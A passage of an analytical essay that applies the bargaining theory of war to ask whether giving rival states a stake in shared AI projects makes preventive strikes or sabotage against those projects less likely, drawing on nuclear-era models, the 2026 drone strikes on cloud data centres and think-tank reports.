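# Do inclusive international institutions make rival states less likely to attack advanced-technology projects?

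## What is the claim, and what counts as an attack?

A preventive attack is a state's use of force, sabotage or cyberattack to stop another state from becoming stronger later. Governments have weighed such attacks on nuclear programmes since the 1940s. Analysts now also discuss them for artificial intelligence (AI), because the most advanced AI systems depend on a small number of very large data centres. An inclusive institution is an international body that gives rival states a formal part in a technology project through money, access, votes, staff or custody of equipment. Some writers on nuclear energy, and more recently on AI, argue that a state included in this way has less reason to attack the project.

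### The claim and its three links

The claim is that a rival state with a stake in a powerful technology project is less likely to attack it. The leading state is the one that hosts or controls the most advanced project. A rival is a state that fears what that project will let the leading state do. A stake is anything the rival would lose if the project were lost and would keep if it went ahead.

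That sentence holds three propositions:

1. The rival has a reason to attack the project.
2. A stake takes away some of that reason.
3. The rival believes that the stake will last.

Any of the three can be false while the other two are true. If the rival was never going to attack, the stake did not keep the peace. If the rival expects the project to end its independence, it may attack however large the benefits it would give up. And a generous stake is worth little if the leading state can cancel it once the technology works. In the bargaining theory of war, this problem is the root cause of preventive attack.

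For AI, the claim is still closer to a hunch than a finding. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Barnett and Scher (2025) list about 400 unanswered questions, including what might move states from threatening each other's AI projects to a verified agreement. They offer one possible answer, benefit-sharing (giving outsiders some of a project's gains without control of it), but do not pursue it further.

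Young (2025), in *Who's Driving?*, sketches a consortium of AI developers and models mathematically when its members would keep cooperating. Young counts a lower risk of strikes among the benefits of openness between members. But the players in the model choose only whether to cooperate, how much computing power to commit and whether to share information, so none of them can attack. The theorem on stable cooperation is therefore about racing, and Young assumes the lower risk of strikes when setting the payoffs.

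Racing is one of several things that people mix up with attack when they argue for shared projects. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a work-in-progress note from a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, proposes a body modelled on the satellite consortium Intelsat. The aims in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, the newsletter edition of the same note, include slowing development down, securing the trained models and keeping any single country from controlling the result. The note also contains a warning that leaving China out could lead to racing or conflict. These are all sensible things to want, but they come apart:

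- Sharing might slow a race and still leave a reason to attack. A state with no AI programme of its own isn't racing anyone, and it may be the most frightened of all.
- Sharing might reduce theft, since a partner need not steal what it already has. Theft leaves the project standing, though, so less theft is no evidence of fewer attacks.
- Sharing might make a project fairer or more legitimate. States put up with a great deal that they consider unfair without bombing it, and a project that most of the world approves of can still terrify one neighbour.

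### Preventive and preemptive, AGI and decisive advantage

A state attacks preemptively when it believes the other side is about to strike, for example because the enemy is fuelling its missiles. A preventive attack responds to a more distant threat, such as a data centre that is under construction and will open in two years. A stake can plausibly discourage only preventive attacks, because a government that expects an imminent strike will not be thinking about its shareholding.

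Writers on AI often call preventive attacks "preemptive". Young warns of "preemptive strikes" that states might launch "based merely on the perception of rival progress". The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2025), a Washington think tank, likewise uses "military preemption" for a policy of making sure that nobody can build a certain capability.

The capability in question is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks that people do. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) defines it more loosely, as human-level performance on a wide variety of tasks. A rival that uses the looser definition will conclude sooner that AGI has arrived, and if it means to attack before that point, it will also attack sooner.

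The rival fears the software less than a decisive strategic advantage, which is enough power for one state to impose its will on all others and keep doing so. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* describes a fairly concrete scenario, which it calls speculative but plausible. The first project to build superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) might automate nearly the whole economy, raise an army very quickly, disarm every other military power without bloodshed and block anyone else from building superintelligence.

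Nuclear weapons are the main obstacle to a state using AGI to dominate its rivals. LawAI, a legal research institute, discusses AI commentator Leopold Aschenbrenner's argument that a superintelligent system could find an enemy's warheads with sensors and disable them with swarms of tiny drones, which would let the first nuclear-armed state with AGI dictate terms to everyone else. LawAI is unsure whether he is right. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, argues the opposite: states can isolate their nuclear command systems from outside networks, and an attempt to disable a whole arsenal would probably miss dozens of warheads. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* adds that no cyberattack has yet disabled an enemy's society, even in Ukraine, where Russia had every incentive to try.

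The sceptics seem to have the stronger case about the early years of AGI. A rival might still attack preventively, because that decision depends on what it believes and how much risk it will accept. A government that puts the chance of permanent subjection at one in ten may still find that intolerable.

### What a rival could hold

Stakes come in five main forms, and the loss of the project would hurt the holder of each in a different way.

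| What the rival holds | What it loses with the project | Why the loss may not stop an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Money, such as shares or loans | Its capital and all later profits | A government that fears for its survival may write the money off |
| Access to the product | A service that its firms, hospitals and ministries have come to rely on | A rival with its own copy of the model loses only the later versions |
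| Votes on how the project runs | Its say over uses that it fears, such as military ones | Destroying the project also puts an end to those uses |
| Staff on site | In an open strike, its own people; in any attack, their training and its view of the work | It can call them home first, and quiet sabotage need not harm them |
| Custody of equipment, such as chips on its own soil | The use of equipment that works only as part of the whole | Equipment that works alone keeps its value after the attack |

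Money and access give a rival more to lose by attacking. Votes and staff mostly reduce its fear of the project, because a rival has less to fear if it can veto military use or has engineers in the building who would notice it. Custody bears on the third link, since a leading state can easily stop paying dividends but would find it harder to take back machines on the rival's territory.

Real proposals combine several forms of inclusion. In Young's consortium, core members would get immediate access to a shared pool of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), full voting rights and seats on technical oversight committees. To qualify, a developer would need perhaps a fifth of the computing capacity of today's leading laboratories and 80 per cent of the best performance on standard tests. Developers that meet only one requirement would get delayed access and limited votes.

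Two features of that design are poorly suited to preventing attacks, which was not Young's main aim. If access means each core member keeps a copy of the weights, a member could destroy a partner's data centre and still have the latest model. The scheme also gives the smallest stake to the developers furthest behind, although a state that is far behind has the most to fear.

### From air strikes to sabotage that nobody admits

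Attacks range from open to covert. At the open end, a state sends missiles or aircraft against a data centre or its power supply. Everyone knows what happened, and the attacker is usually known within hours. At the covert end, a cyberattack or an infiltrator sets the work back and leaves the owner unsure whether the fault was its own. Killing scientists falls in between because it is violent and public, but governments seldom admit to it, as with the assassinations of Iranian nuclear scientists from 2010 onward. Espionage does not count as an attack here because it leaves the project running, although an owner who discovers an intruder may not be able to tell whether the aim is spying or sabotage.

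Deniable attacks are harder to deter than open ones because punishing an attacker requires knowing who it is. The CNAS analyst Jacob Stokes makes this point about cyberattacks on an AGI project, which he writes "might not provoke large-scale retaliation" (quoted in Wilkins, 2026, *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*). An inclusive institution that relies on the threat of expulsion has the same problem, because its members must identify a saboteur before they can expel it.

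A stake has one advantage over a threat. If the project is destroyed, the rival's shares become worthless whether or not anyone finds out who did it, so a stake should discourage secret destruction about as well as open destruction. But a saboteur rarely needs to destroy anything. A rival that wants a year to catch up can delay the project by a year, keep its seat and its dividends, and lose only the profits lost to the delay. Most of the losses in the table above become very small under that kind of attack.

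In Barnett and Scher's "Threat of Sabotage" scenario, AI progress is slow because states keep threatening each other's projects and sometimes carry out the threat. The scenario resembles Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposed deterrence arrangement. It lasts only while each side can see what the other is building and can sabotage it. Security has to be strong enough to keep terrorists from stealing the technology but weak enough for rival governments to get in. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war in this scenario as high.

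### Two events of 2026

On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones damaged three data centres belonging to Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing arm. The company said drones directly struck two sites in the United Arab Emirates, and another that landed nearby damaged a third in Bahrain (Fortune, 2026). According to the Uptime Institute, which studies data-centre reliability, this was the first confirmed military attack on a cloud provider of such size (Tom's Hardware, *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*). *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reported that banks, payment systems and delivery apps across the region lost service.

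These strikes were retaliation in a wider war, not preventive attacks on an AI project. Bisnow's *Iranian Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers* places them within a barrage that Iran fired at several Gulf states the day after American and Israeli strikes killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Kahn quotes a statement from Iran's Fars News Agency that the Bahrain site was targeted deliberately, to find out how much such centres help the enemy's armed forces and spies. According to Kahn, the American military does run some of its work on Amazon's cloud, including intelligence tasks that use Anthropic's AI model Claude. Nobody has established whether the strikes disrupted any of that work. The stated military purpose concerned what the centres were doing at the time, and nothing in the episode suggests that Iran wanted to stop a future AGI.

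The strikes do show that a state can find a data centre, reach it and put it out of action with ordinary weapons, and that at least one state has been willing to. The sites are also getting larger. The Modern War Institute at West Point, the US military academy, points to planned campuses such as an eleven-gigawatt site in Texas and expects them to become strategic assets that need defending. Abu Dhabi, well within Iran's reach, is the planned site of what Kahn describes as the largest AI facility outside the United States.

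The second event was an argument about prevention proper. On 27 August 2026 CNAS published *Superpowers and AGI*, in which Stokes, a former national security official in the Obama administration, assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists and asks how the United States and China would behave. In one case, China is ahead and the United States is what Stokes calls the "laggard state". The *South China Morning Post* covered the report on 4 September, and the Chinese-language news site 华侨网 (2026) relayed that story in *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议“军事打击”中国数据中心*. According to 华侨网, Stokes's options included military strikes on the data centres that train and run a Chinese AGI, including preventive strikes before China had finished building it. At an online event, Stokes also urged the Pentagon and the National Security Agency to start working out what intelligence would justify such a step.

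The reaction was hostile. 华侨网 called the idea reckless in the extreme in its headline, echoing William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight in Washington, who warned of a shooting war between two nuclear powers. Stokes is more cautious than the headlines suggest. The French site Developpez.com, in *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager des frappes militaires*, quotes him as calling strikes the most dangerous option and the most likely to end in war. CNAS formally recommends a scenario exercise to test when and how the United States might intervene. It also doubts that AGI would automatically bring geopolitical dominance, since a state would first have to convert it into wealth and military power, and might fail.

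Most American writers on the subject treat the United States as the leading state and ask what China might do about it. In Stokes's scenario the United States is the rival, and a former official considers a preventive attack at least worth planning for, which is some evidence for the first link of the claim. The other CNAS recommendations include diplomatic channels with China, preparations to reverse engineer or steal Chinese AGI, and measures to keep American technology from helping China's AI development. None of them would give either country a stake in the other's project.

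## Why would a state attack a rival's project?

A government that attacks a rival's project risks war, so it would need a strong reason to attack rather than negotiate. Political scientists look for that reason in the bargaining theory of war, which they developed to explain wars in general and have recently applied to AI.

### Why some deal always beats war

War destroys things that both sides want, so both would do better to agree beforehand on whatever settlement the war would end in. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, calls this the central puzzle about war and asks what stops sensible governments from making such a deal.

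In his basic model, two states dispute a prize. Suppose one has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war for it, and fighting would cost each side a tenth of the prize's value. After these costs, the stronger state can expect 50 per cent of the prize from a war and the weaker state 30 per cent. Any peaceful split that gives the stronger state between 50 and 70 per cent therefore leaves both better off than fighting would. Such a range exists whenever war is costly. A state's expectation of gain is therefore not enough to explain why it fought, since a bargain could have given it more.

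Fearon gives two main reasons why governments may fail to reach a deal that would avoid war. They may misjudge each other, because each has reason to hide or exaggerate what it knows about its own strength and resolve. Or they may agree on the facts but have no deal they can rely on, because one of them will later gain from breaking it. Fearon argues that this second problem, called a commitment problem, causes preventive war.

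### A worked example

Suppose the leading state and its rival are dividing a prize worth, in invented numbers, 100 now and 1,000 over the future. They are evenly matched today, but the leading state's project will soon make it far stronger.

If the rival attacks now, it keeps half of today's 100 and half of the future 1,000, but loses 100 by attacking, which leaves 450. If it waits, the leading state can give it at most all of today's 100. Once the technology works, the rival will be too weak to hold out for more than 5 per cent of the future 1,000, or 50. Waiting is worth at most 150, so the rival attacks.

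| Cost of attacking | Value of attacking | Most that waiting can bring | What the rival does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 450 | 150 | Attacks |
| 300 | 250 | 150 | Attacks |
| 400 | 150 | 150 | Has no preference |
| Above 400 | Below 150 | 150 | Waits |

Tripling the cost of an attack does not change the rival's decision. An attack saves 45 per cent of the future for the rival, worth 450, but gives up the extra 50 that the leading state would have handed over today, so the rival breaks even at a cost of 400.

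A better deal exists. The whole prize is worth 1,100, and at the original cost the rival would settle for a little over 450. That would leave the leading state with almost 650, compared with the 550 it would get from a war before counting its own losses. But the leading state has only 100 to give today, so it must provide the other 350 by promising the rival 35 per cent of the future prize. By then, the rival will be able to insist on only 5 per cent. The leading state may make the promise sincerely, but the rival still has no reason to expect that this government or the next will keep it.

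### How large a shift it takes

Fearon's own version runs over an unlimited number of rounds. The leading state would win a war with probability p₁ in the first round and with a higher probability, p₂, in every later one. The rival's cost of fighting is c. A further number, δ, lies between 0 and 1 and measures how much governments care about the next round compared with this one. The rival attacks at once if

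δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

The left side of the inequality is roughly the size of the coming shift in power. The right side is the cost of war, which counts for less the more governments value the future. When they value it almost as much as the present (δ close to 1), almost any shift is large enough to satisfy the inequality.

*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) sets a higher threshold for attack. In its model, war destroys a fixed fraction d of the prize in every round, so the losses never become negligible relative to the long-term stakes. If governments care a great deal about the future, the rival is sure to attack when the leading state's chance of winning jumps by more than d/(1 − d). The jump has to exceed 25 percentage points if war would destroy a fifth of the prize, and 50 points if it would destroy a third. If war would destroy half or more, no jump is large enough.

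The speed of a shift in power matters as well as its size. Powell's general rule is that bargaining breaks down when power shifts by more in a single round than the two sides would save by staying at peace. If a leading state gained the same strength over twenty rounds, it could make small concessions in each round to keep the rival from attacking.

In these models, a rival may attack even if it doesn't expect to be invaded. Fearon writes that it attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept once the other side is stronger. In his example, from 1914, German leaders watched Russia's army grow and expected a stronger Russia to push harder in the Balkans, which might break up Germany's ally, Austria-Hungary. Russia might well have liked to promise restraint there, but Fearon calls such a promise "so obviously unenforceable as to not be worth proposing". He does not claim that this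 fear alone caused the First World War. German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would give way, and the fear made them more willing to gamble that it would.

Fearon mentions one practice that sometimes removed the motive for a preventive war. In the old European balance of power, states that gained territory were supposed to let their rivals gain some too, which diplomats called compensation. Territory was a source of military strength that the rival could keep and defend, so nobody had to trust a promise about the future.

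### When the rival has to guess

Unlike the two governments in the example, which know exactly what is coming, real governments have to guess, starting with whether the dangerous programme exists. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, point out that most large, rapid shifts in power come from decisions to invest in arms. If a rival can see such a decision, its threat of preventive war deters the investment and peace holds. If it can't, the other state may be tempted to finish the work in secret and then reveal it. Knowing this, the rival may attack without conclusive evidence that the programme exists.

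A rival might need little evidence to justify an attack. Suppose, in the same example, that it is unsure whether the project will ever deliver the technology it fears. If the project won't, the rival goes on getting half of everything without a fight, worth 550. If it will, the leading state won't reveal this by making an unusually generous offer, so the rival gets half of today's prize and 5 per cent of the future, worth 100. If the rival loses 100 by attacking, it ends up with 450 in either case, so it does better to attack once it puts the chance of a real threat above about 22 per cent. If it loses 300 by attacking, it would have to be about 67 per cent sure. The less a state loses by attacking, the weaker the evidence it needs, which is a reason to worry about deniable sabotage.

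In Debs and Monteiro's model, openness keeps the peace because the rival's threat of attack deters the other state from building. A government determined to have AGI would have little reason to accept this arrangement. Better information also doesn't always make states less hostile. Powell gives the example of Britain, which was unsure of Hitler's aims until he occupied what was left of Czechoslovakia in 1939. Britain then became more certain about him and less willing to accommodate him. Likewise, if an inspector confirms that a rival's project is as powerful as people feared, the reason to attack remains even though the uncertainty is gone.

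Uncertainty about the size of a coming power shift seems to reduce the danger of war. In the model in *Peaceful Uncertainty*, states must use their own and their adversaries' past and present capabilities to estimate how power will shift. Commitment problems still cause wars in this model, but fewer than in standard models, where everyone foresees the shift. According to RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, uncertainty about AGI might make the pressure for preventive action especially strong, but it might also discourage leaders from taking a great gamble while the danger is vague and they don't know how far off it is.

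With AI, governments will be uncertain about both questions. Satellites can find a data centre, but they can't measure how capable the model inside it is. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, note that AI can't be counted like planes or missiles and that existing measures of its abilities are imprecise, so governments will probably disagree about who is ahead. The political scientist Sarah Kreps thinks this period of uncertainty before AGI arrives is the main danger. In her chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, she argues that a faster and more open race might be safer because states would spend less time guessing. Miles Brundage, in the same collection, thinks speed is the problem because it pushes companies and governments to cut corners.

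### What leaders would have to believe

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a working paper, bring the theory to AI directly. They define AGI as AI that can match or exceed human performance across a broad spectrum of tasks. They leave aside whether it is technically near and ask what it would do to international politics if it were. The published version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, came out from RAND, an American research organisation. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, an issue of a newsletter on AI research, quotes its four variables:

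- the kind of shift in the balance of power that leaders expect
- how well different preventive strategies would work
- what those strategies would cost
- whether leaders think that conflict with the other state is coming anyway, either as war or as excessive demands once it is stronger

All four variables appear in the worked example. The expected shift is the fall in the rival's share of the future from 50 per cent to 5, and the fourth variable is whether the leading state would press its advantage that far. The effectiveness of an attack is the share of the future that it secures for the rival. Burdette and Demelash propose to reduce that share by developing AI in dispersed, hardened and redundant data centres. If an attack on such a network secured only 20 per cent of the future instead of 50, attacking would be worth 50 plus 200 minus 100, or 150, which is no better than waiting.

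They find that an attack is most likely if leaders believe AGI will bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to come fast and the first state's lead to last. Each of these beliefs is open to dispute. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), for example, leaves open whether an early lead in AGI would reinforce itself or fade, as leads in earlier general-purpose technologies did. Clark infers from the finding that people who persuade governments that AI will transform the world may also be making an attack more likely. The same applies to anyone who promotes a shared project to a rival by stressing its enormous benefits.

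Burdette and Demelash judge the probability of a war over AI to be low in absolute terms, which limits how much any institution could reduce it. If the chance were 4 per cent, an institution that halved it would remove two percentage points. That reduction could still be well worth having if the war would be between nuclear powers, but nobody could tell afterwards that the institution had made a difference. The estimate covers only war, and a state can sabotage a project without starting one, so the chance of some kind of attack must be higher. Burdette and Demelash give no figure for it.

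They also judge a preventive attack relatively more likely to come from a state trying to preserve a monopoly on AGI than from one trying to prevent a monopoly, which weakens the case for inclusion. The bargaining theory may explain why. A state that has AGI first and sees others catching up is about to lose relative power, like the rival in the example, and its new capabilities may let it attack with little loss to itself. In that case the leading state would attack its rivals' projects. Giving the rivals shares in its own project would not restrain it unless they closed theirs as part of the deal.

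### Is the danger large or small?

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues against an American race to superintelligence using the assumptions of people who favor one. They assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and put their own survival first. Katzke and Futerman conclude that, on those assumptions, China and Russia would see an American project as a threat to their existence and might attack it before it was finished.

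Katzke and Futerman argue that a limited attack on a nuclear power such as the United States might not escalate into full nuclear war. The attacker could use cyber operations, conventional weapons or, at the extreme, small nuclear weapons. The United States would want to avoid nuclear war too, so the attacker might reasonably doubt that it would retaliate fully. The attacker might also prefer the risk of full retaliation to permanent subjection.

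They see only three ways for the leading state to race without running a serious risk of war:

- Its rivals might not have grasped what superintelligence would do. But then they aren't racing, and the leading state has no need to race either.
- It might hide how far it has got. A project of that size would probably give itself away through its energy use, its supply chains and the movements of its researchers.
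- Its rivals might expect to win. That takes a very close race, in which nobody has time to spare for safety.

If rivals can steal the research, they keep up and the leading state gains nothing by racing. Tighter security can prevent the theft, but it also gives rivals more reason to attack, and a project locked down in one place is an easier target.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back than race if the other also holds back. In their illustration, both states get 10 if neither races and 1 if both do. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will. This result depends on the low payoff for racing alone, which Katzke and Futerman chose because they think the winner might lose control of the system or see its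 own democracy collapse. A government that dismissed those risks would put that payoff well above 10 and race whatever the other side did. The game does not include attack as an option, so it cannot be used to estimate how likely an attack is.

If their assumptions hold, an institution would have a great deal of danger to remove, and offering money would do little to remove it, because a state that fears for its existence wants assurance that it will survive. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game on the race to superintelligence in which the runners-up regularly ended up in direct military conflict. The game's designers blamed this partly on the lack of any treaty protecting other states' autonomy.

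Fearon rejects the first assumption. In "One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution", a 2025 chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, he argues that AGI will not undo mutual nuclear vulnerability, the condition in which each side can destroy the other no matter who strikes first. A disarming first strike would be immensely complicated, and nobody could rehearse it under real conditions. The defender could use decoys, move its weapons at random and find other ways to deliver a warhead. A perfect missile defence would face similar problems. Even a state with a huge economic and conventional military lead could not safely invade a nuclear-armed one. Fearon worries more that AGI will put weapons of mass destruction within reach of small groups and help them subvert whole societies.

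On this view, nuclear weapons change the worked example in two ways. They keep the rival's share of the future from falling very far, and at a cost of 100 an attack is worthwhile only if that share would otherwise drop below 35 per cent. They also raise the cost of attacking, because a nuclear war would destroy well over half of anything two states could be fighting over, and by Powell's rule no shift in power justifies starting such a war. Between nuclear powers, an institution would then have little danger to remove and would need to be justified on other grounds. A rival without nuclear weapons would not have this protection against a large fall in its share.

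Governments may not share Fearon's confidence. Karl Mueller and Brundage both argue in the same collection that a state might strike because it wrongly believes its deterrent is about to fail. Rendall and colleagues similarly reply to Fearon that even unjustified fears of a first strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis, though their point is mainly about preemptive attack. A state can also underestimate a threat. According to the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), influential people in China appear more sceptical than their American counterparts that today's language models will scale up to superintelligence. China has less reason to attack while that scepticism lasts. But if the sceptics prove wrong, China will discover the shift in power late, when it is large and imminent, and Powell's model predicts war under those conditions.

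Fearon's earlier article also makes his later chapter less reassuring. German leaders in 1914 had reason to fear Russia's rise even without expecting conquest, because they expected to have to accept whatever a stronger Russia did in the Balkans. A nuclear arsenal would keep a rival of the first AGI power from being invaded, but it would not protect the rival's export markets, alliances or claims to disputed territory. Such losses could hardly justify a war between nuclear powers, but they might well justify an inexpensive cyberattack that nobody can trace.

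## How could a stake in the project change that calculation?

In the worked example, the rival attacks because attacking is worth 450 to it and waiting is worth at most 150. A stake in the project would make waiting worth more, and we can use the same numbers to roughly estimate how large the stake would have to be.

### How large a share is enough?

Suppose the leading state can guarantee the rival a share, s, of the future prize, however weak the rival becomes. If the two go on splitting today's 100 evenly, waiting brings the rival 50 now and 1,000 × s later. The rival no longer gains by attacking once 50 + 1,000 × s reaches 450, at a share of 40 per cent. If the leading state also gave up its half of today's prize, 35 per cent would be enough. The example assumes that the guarantee holds, but the commitment problem gives the rival good reason to doubt it.

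Forty per cent is a lot to give a state that would otherwise end up with 5 per cent. The share has to be that large because the rival compares it with the half it could secure by fighting. If an attack cost 300 instead of 100, attacking would be worth only 250, and a 20 per cent share would be enough.

The technology can also lower the threshold. So far the future has been worth 1,000 with or without the project. Suppose instead that the finished project would double that value to 2,000, and that an attack would destroy the project, keeping the value at 1,000. Attacking is still worth 450, but each percentage point of the future is now worth 20 to the rival rather than 10. At the original cost of attack, the threshold again falls to 20 per cent.

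| Situation | Value of attacking | Smallest share that prevents an attack | Largest share the leading state would give |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack costs nothing | 550 | 50% | 50% |
| Attack costs 100 | 450 | 40% | 50% |
| Attack costs 300 | 250 | 20% | 50% |
| Attack costs 100, project doubles the future | 450 | 20% | 75% |
| Attack costs 300, project doubles the future | 250 | 10% | 75% |

The last column assumes that the leading state would get 550 from a war, ignoring its own losses, and so would never offer a share that left it with less than 550. When the rival loses nothing by attacking, the smallest share it would accept equals the largest share the leading state would offer. There is then room for a deal only if the leading state would itself lose something in a war.

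A stake in the project therefore deters rivals best when an attack would already have serious consequences for the attacker and the technology increases the total benefits to be shared. This is a problem for the claim that inclusive institutions make attacks less likely, because deniable sabotage has the fewest consequences for the attacker and is therefore the hardest kind of attack to deter with a stake.

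The doubling may also make the stake look better than it is. Twenty per cent of 2,000 is worth the same to the rival as 40 per cent of 1,000, but it leaves the leading state with 1,600 instead of 600. If the leading state can turn that wealth into weapons, the rival may be just as rich with the 20 per cent stake but much less safe.

### Profits, votes, information and people on site

In the arithmetic above, the rival holds back because it would forfeit its share of the gains. That prospect discourages secret destruction as well as open destruction, but it hardly discourages delay. If the dividends would run for twenty years, sabotage that delays the project by one year would deprive the rival of only roughly a twentieth of its stake. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), who proposed MAIM, describe attacks ranging from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres, and the prospect of lost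 gains discourages the strikes most.

Giving the rival a say over dangerous uses reduces its fear of the project. If a veto over military uses left the rival strong enough to hold out for 25 per cent of the future instead of 5, the leading state would have to guarantee only another 15 points to reach 40. Such a veto reduces what the rival gains from every kind of attack, including cheap and deniable ones. It might also mean that the logic of MAIM no longer applies to the project, since the sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues describe is a response to a bid for "unilateral AI dominance".

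A little experimental evidence suggests that people respond to the size of a coming shift in power. Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022), in *Preventive Wars*, had volunteers play a two-stage bargaining game. In each stage the rising power made an offer, and the declining power accepted it or fought. The rising power's chance of winning increased between the stages, and the volunteers fought fewer preventive wars when it increased by less. This result agrees with the theory, though volunteers in a laboratory may not act as cabinets would in a national emergency.

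Better information about the project can prevent open or covert attacks that are based on a mistake. In *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War*, Bas and Coe (2016) model a state that has only imperfect information about another's nuclear programme. If the two have no deal, the first state waits until the bomb seems imminent and then attacks. Sometimes it misjudges the programme's progress and fights an unnecessary war, or doesn't notice how close the bomb is until it has been built. If the rival had engineers inside the project, they could help it avoid an unnecessary attack, but they could also help it choose the last safe moment to attack.

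Information and a share of the profits reinforce each other. In the earlier example of uncertainty, the rival attacked once it put the chance of a real threat above 22 per cent. Suppose it is guaranteed a 30 per cent share if the threat turns out to be real. That share is too small to prevent an attack if the rival is certain of the threat. But it raises the value of waiting in the bad case from 100 to 350, so attacking makes sense only if the rival puts the chance of a real threat above 50 per cent. A modest stake could therefore be useful early on, when nobody knows whether the technology will work, but become insufficient as evidence mounts that it will.

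A rival with its own people or property on site would lose more by attacking. If the future is worth 1,000, each additional 100 the rival would lose lowers the share needed to deter it by ten percentage points. The deterrent is strongest against missiles and bombs, which would kill the rival's engineers and wreck its machines. It also covers physical sabotage that damages equipment the rival owns, but not a cyberattack that quietly corrupts a training run. If the rival calls its staff home before an open strike, their sudden departure would at least give the leading state some warning.

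### Sharing power instead of profits

Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, asks why a rising state would not simply give up some of its future strength. In standard models of preventive war, states can bargain over a prize, but outside events fix their power. In practice, states regularly bargain over power too, by agreeing to scrap weapons, pull troops back from borders and swap territory.

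In Chadefaux's model, two states divide a territory in each of two periods. As in Fearon's and Powell's models, a large enough shift in power between the periods leads them to fight in the first. Chadefaux then lets the states bargain over military resources as well as territory, and makes each state's chance of victory depend on how much of those resources it holds. With this change, the two states never fight, however large or fast the shift would otherwise have been. By handing over resources today, the rising state changes what it will be able to demand tomorrow, so its rival doesn't have to trust a promise.

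Chadefaux's examples include the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 and the European Coal and Steel Community. Before the treaty, the United States had a larger economy than Britain and had announced that it would build a navy "second to none". It agreed to limits instead, and the deal involved destroying 15 existing ships and 11 unfinished ones. The Community put French and German heavy industry under a common authority in 1951. The authority could fine members but could not physically force them to comply. He thinks its monitoring was still useful because it would give early warning, and any sustained breach would be plainly deliberate.

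For AI, the nearest equivalent to the ships is probably advanced chips. A leading state could transfer enough of them to keep the rival nearly as strong as it is today. In the worked example, the rival would need enough strength to claim 40 per cent of the future, compared with the 50 per cent it could claim now. The leading state would keep only ten of the 45 percentage points it expected to gain from the project. It would still do better than in a war, but a government that wanted the project for dominance would give up most of what it hoped to gain.

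The peaceful result depends on complete information and on power that states can transfer in any amount. Chadefaux notes that knowledge, training and morale are nearly impossible to transfer, but he thinks they mostly multiply material strength, so states can compensate by adjusting the material part. He finds a first nuclear weapon harder to deal with, because acquiring it makes a state's power jump, with no useful step in between. A concession may then be too small to reassure the rival, or so large that the state making it feels threatened instead. Chips are easy to divide, but a trained model that gave its owner a decisive strategic advantage would be more like a first nuclear weapon.

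The result also weakens when the prize produces power, as money does. War can then return if the rising state is impatient and the declining state is patient, because the declining state wants a large transfer now to protect itself later and the rising state is unwilling to give up so much today. Chadefaux suggests that a rising democracy and a declining autocracy might be the worst pairing, on the guess that autocrats are more patient, but he warns that nobody can observe patience directly. An American project that China feared would fit that pairing.

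Even a leading state that is willing to share power has to consider its other rivals and opposition at home. Giving power to one rival also weakens it against the others, and Chadefaux shows that this can lead two states to war even if they could have reached a settlement with no other states involved. A transfer of chips to China, for instance, might make the United States less secure against Russia. Voters and military officers may also resist. In 1930 Japan's prime minister, Hamaguchi, signed a follow-up to the Washington treaty that many in the army and on the right regarded as treason, and someone later tried to assassinate him.

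### Paying states not to build the bomb

Research on nuclear bargaining looks like the closest match to the claim about AI, but it covers deals in which the state with the weapons programme receives concessions and stops building. In a shared AI project, the state with the programme gives its rival a stake and continues building. Because of this difference, only part of the theory applies to AI.

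Spaniel (2019), in *The Theory of Butter-for-Bombs Agreements*, models a state that could build nuclear weapons at a cost and an opponent that could attack it or pay it. Three outcomes are possible:

- If the opponent has a credible threat of preventive war, the state doesn't build.
- If weapons cost too much, it doesn't build either, and nobody has to pay it.
- In the range between, the opponent offers concessions worth about as much as the programme, and the state accepts at once.

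The deals in the middle range last because the state can start building weapons again if the concessions stop. Both sides also gain from the money the state saves by not building. Duck of Minerva's *Explaining Butter for Bombs Agreements* (2012), which describes an earlier version of the model, stresses that the cost of building has to be bearable but unattractive. If weapons are too cheap, the state would gain so much bargaining power that its opponent would rather attack than make concessions. That version also assumes that nobody can build in secret.

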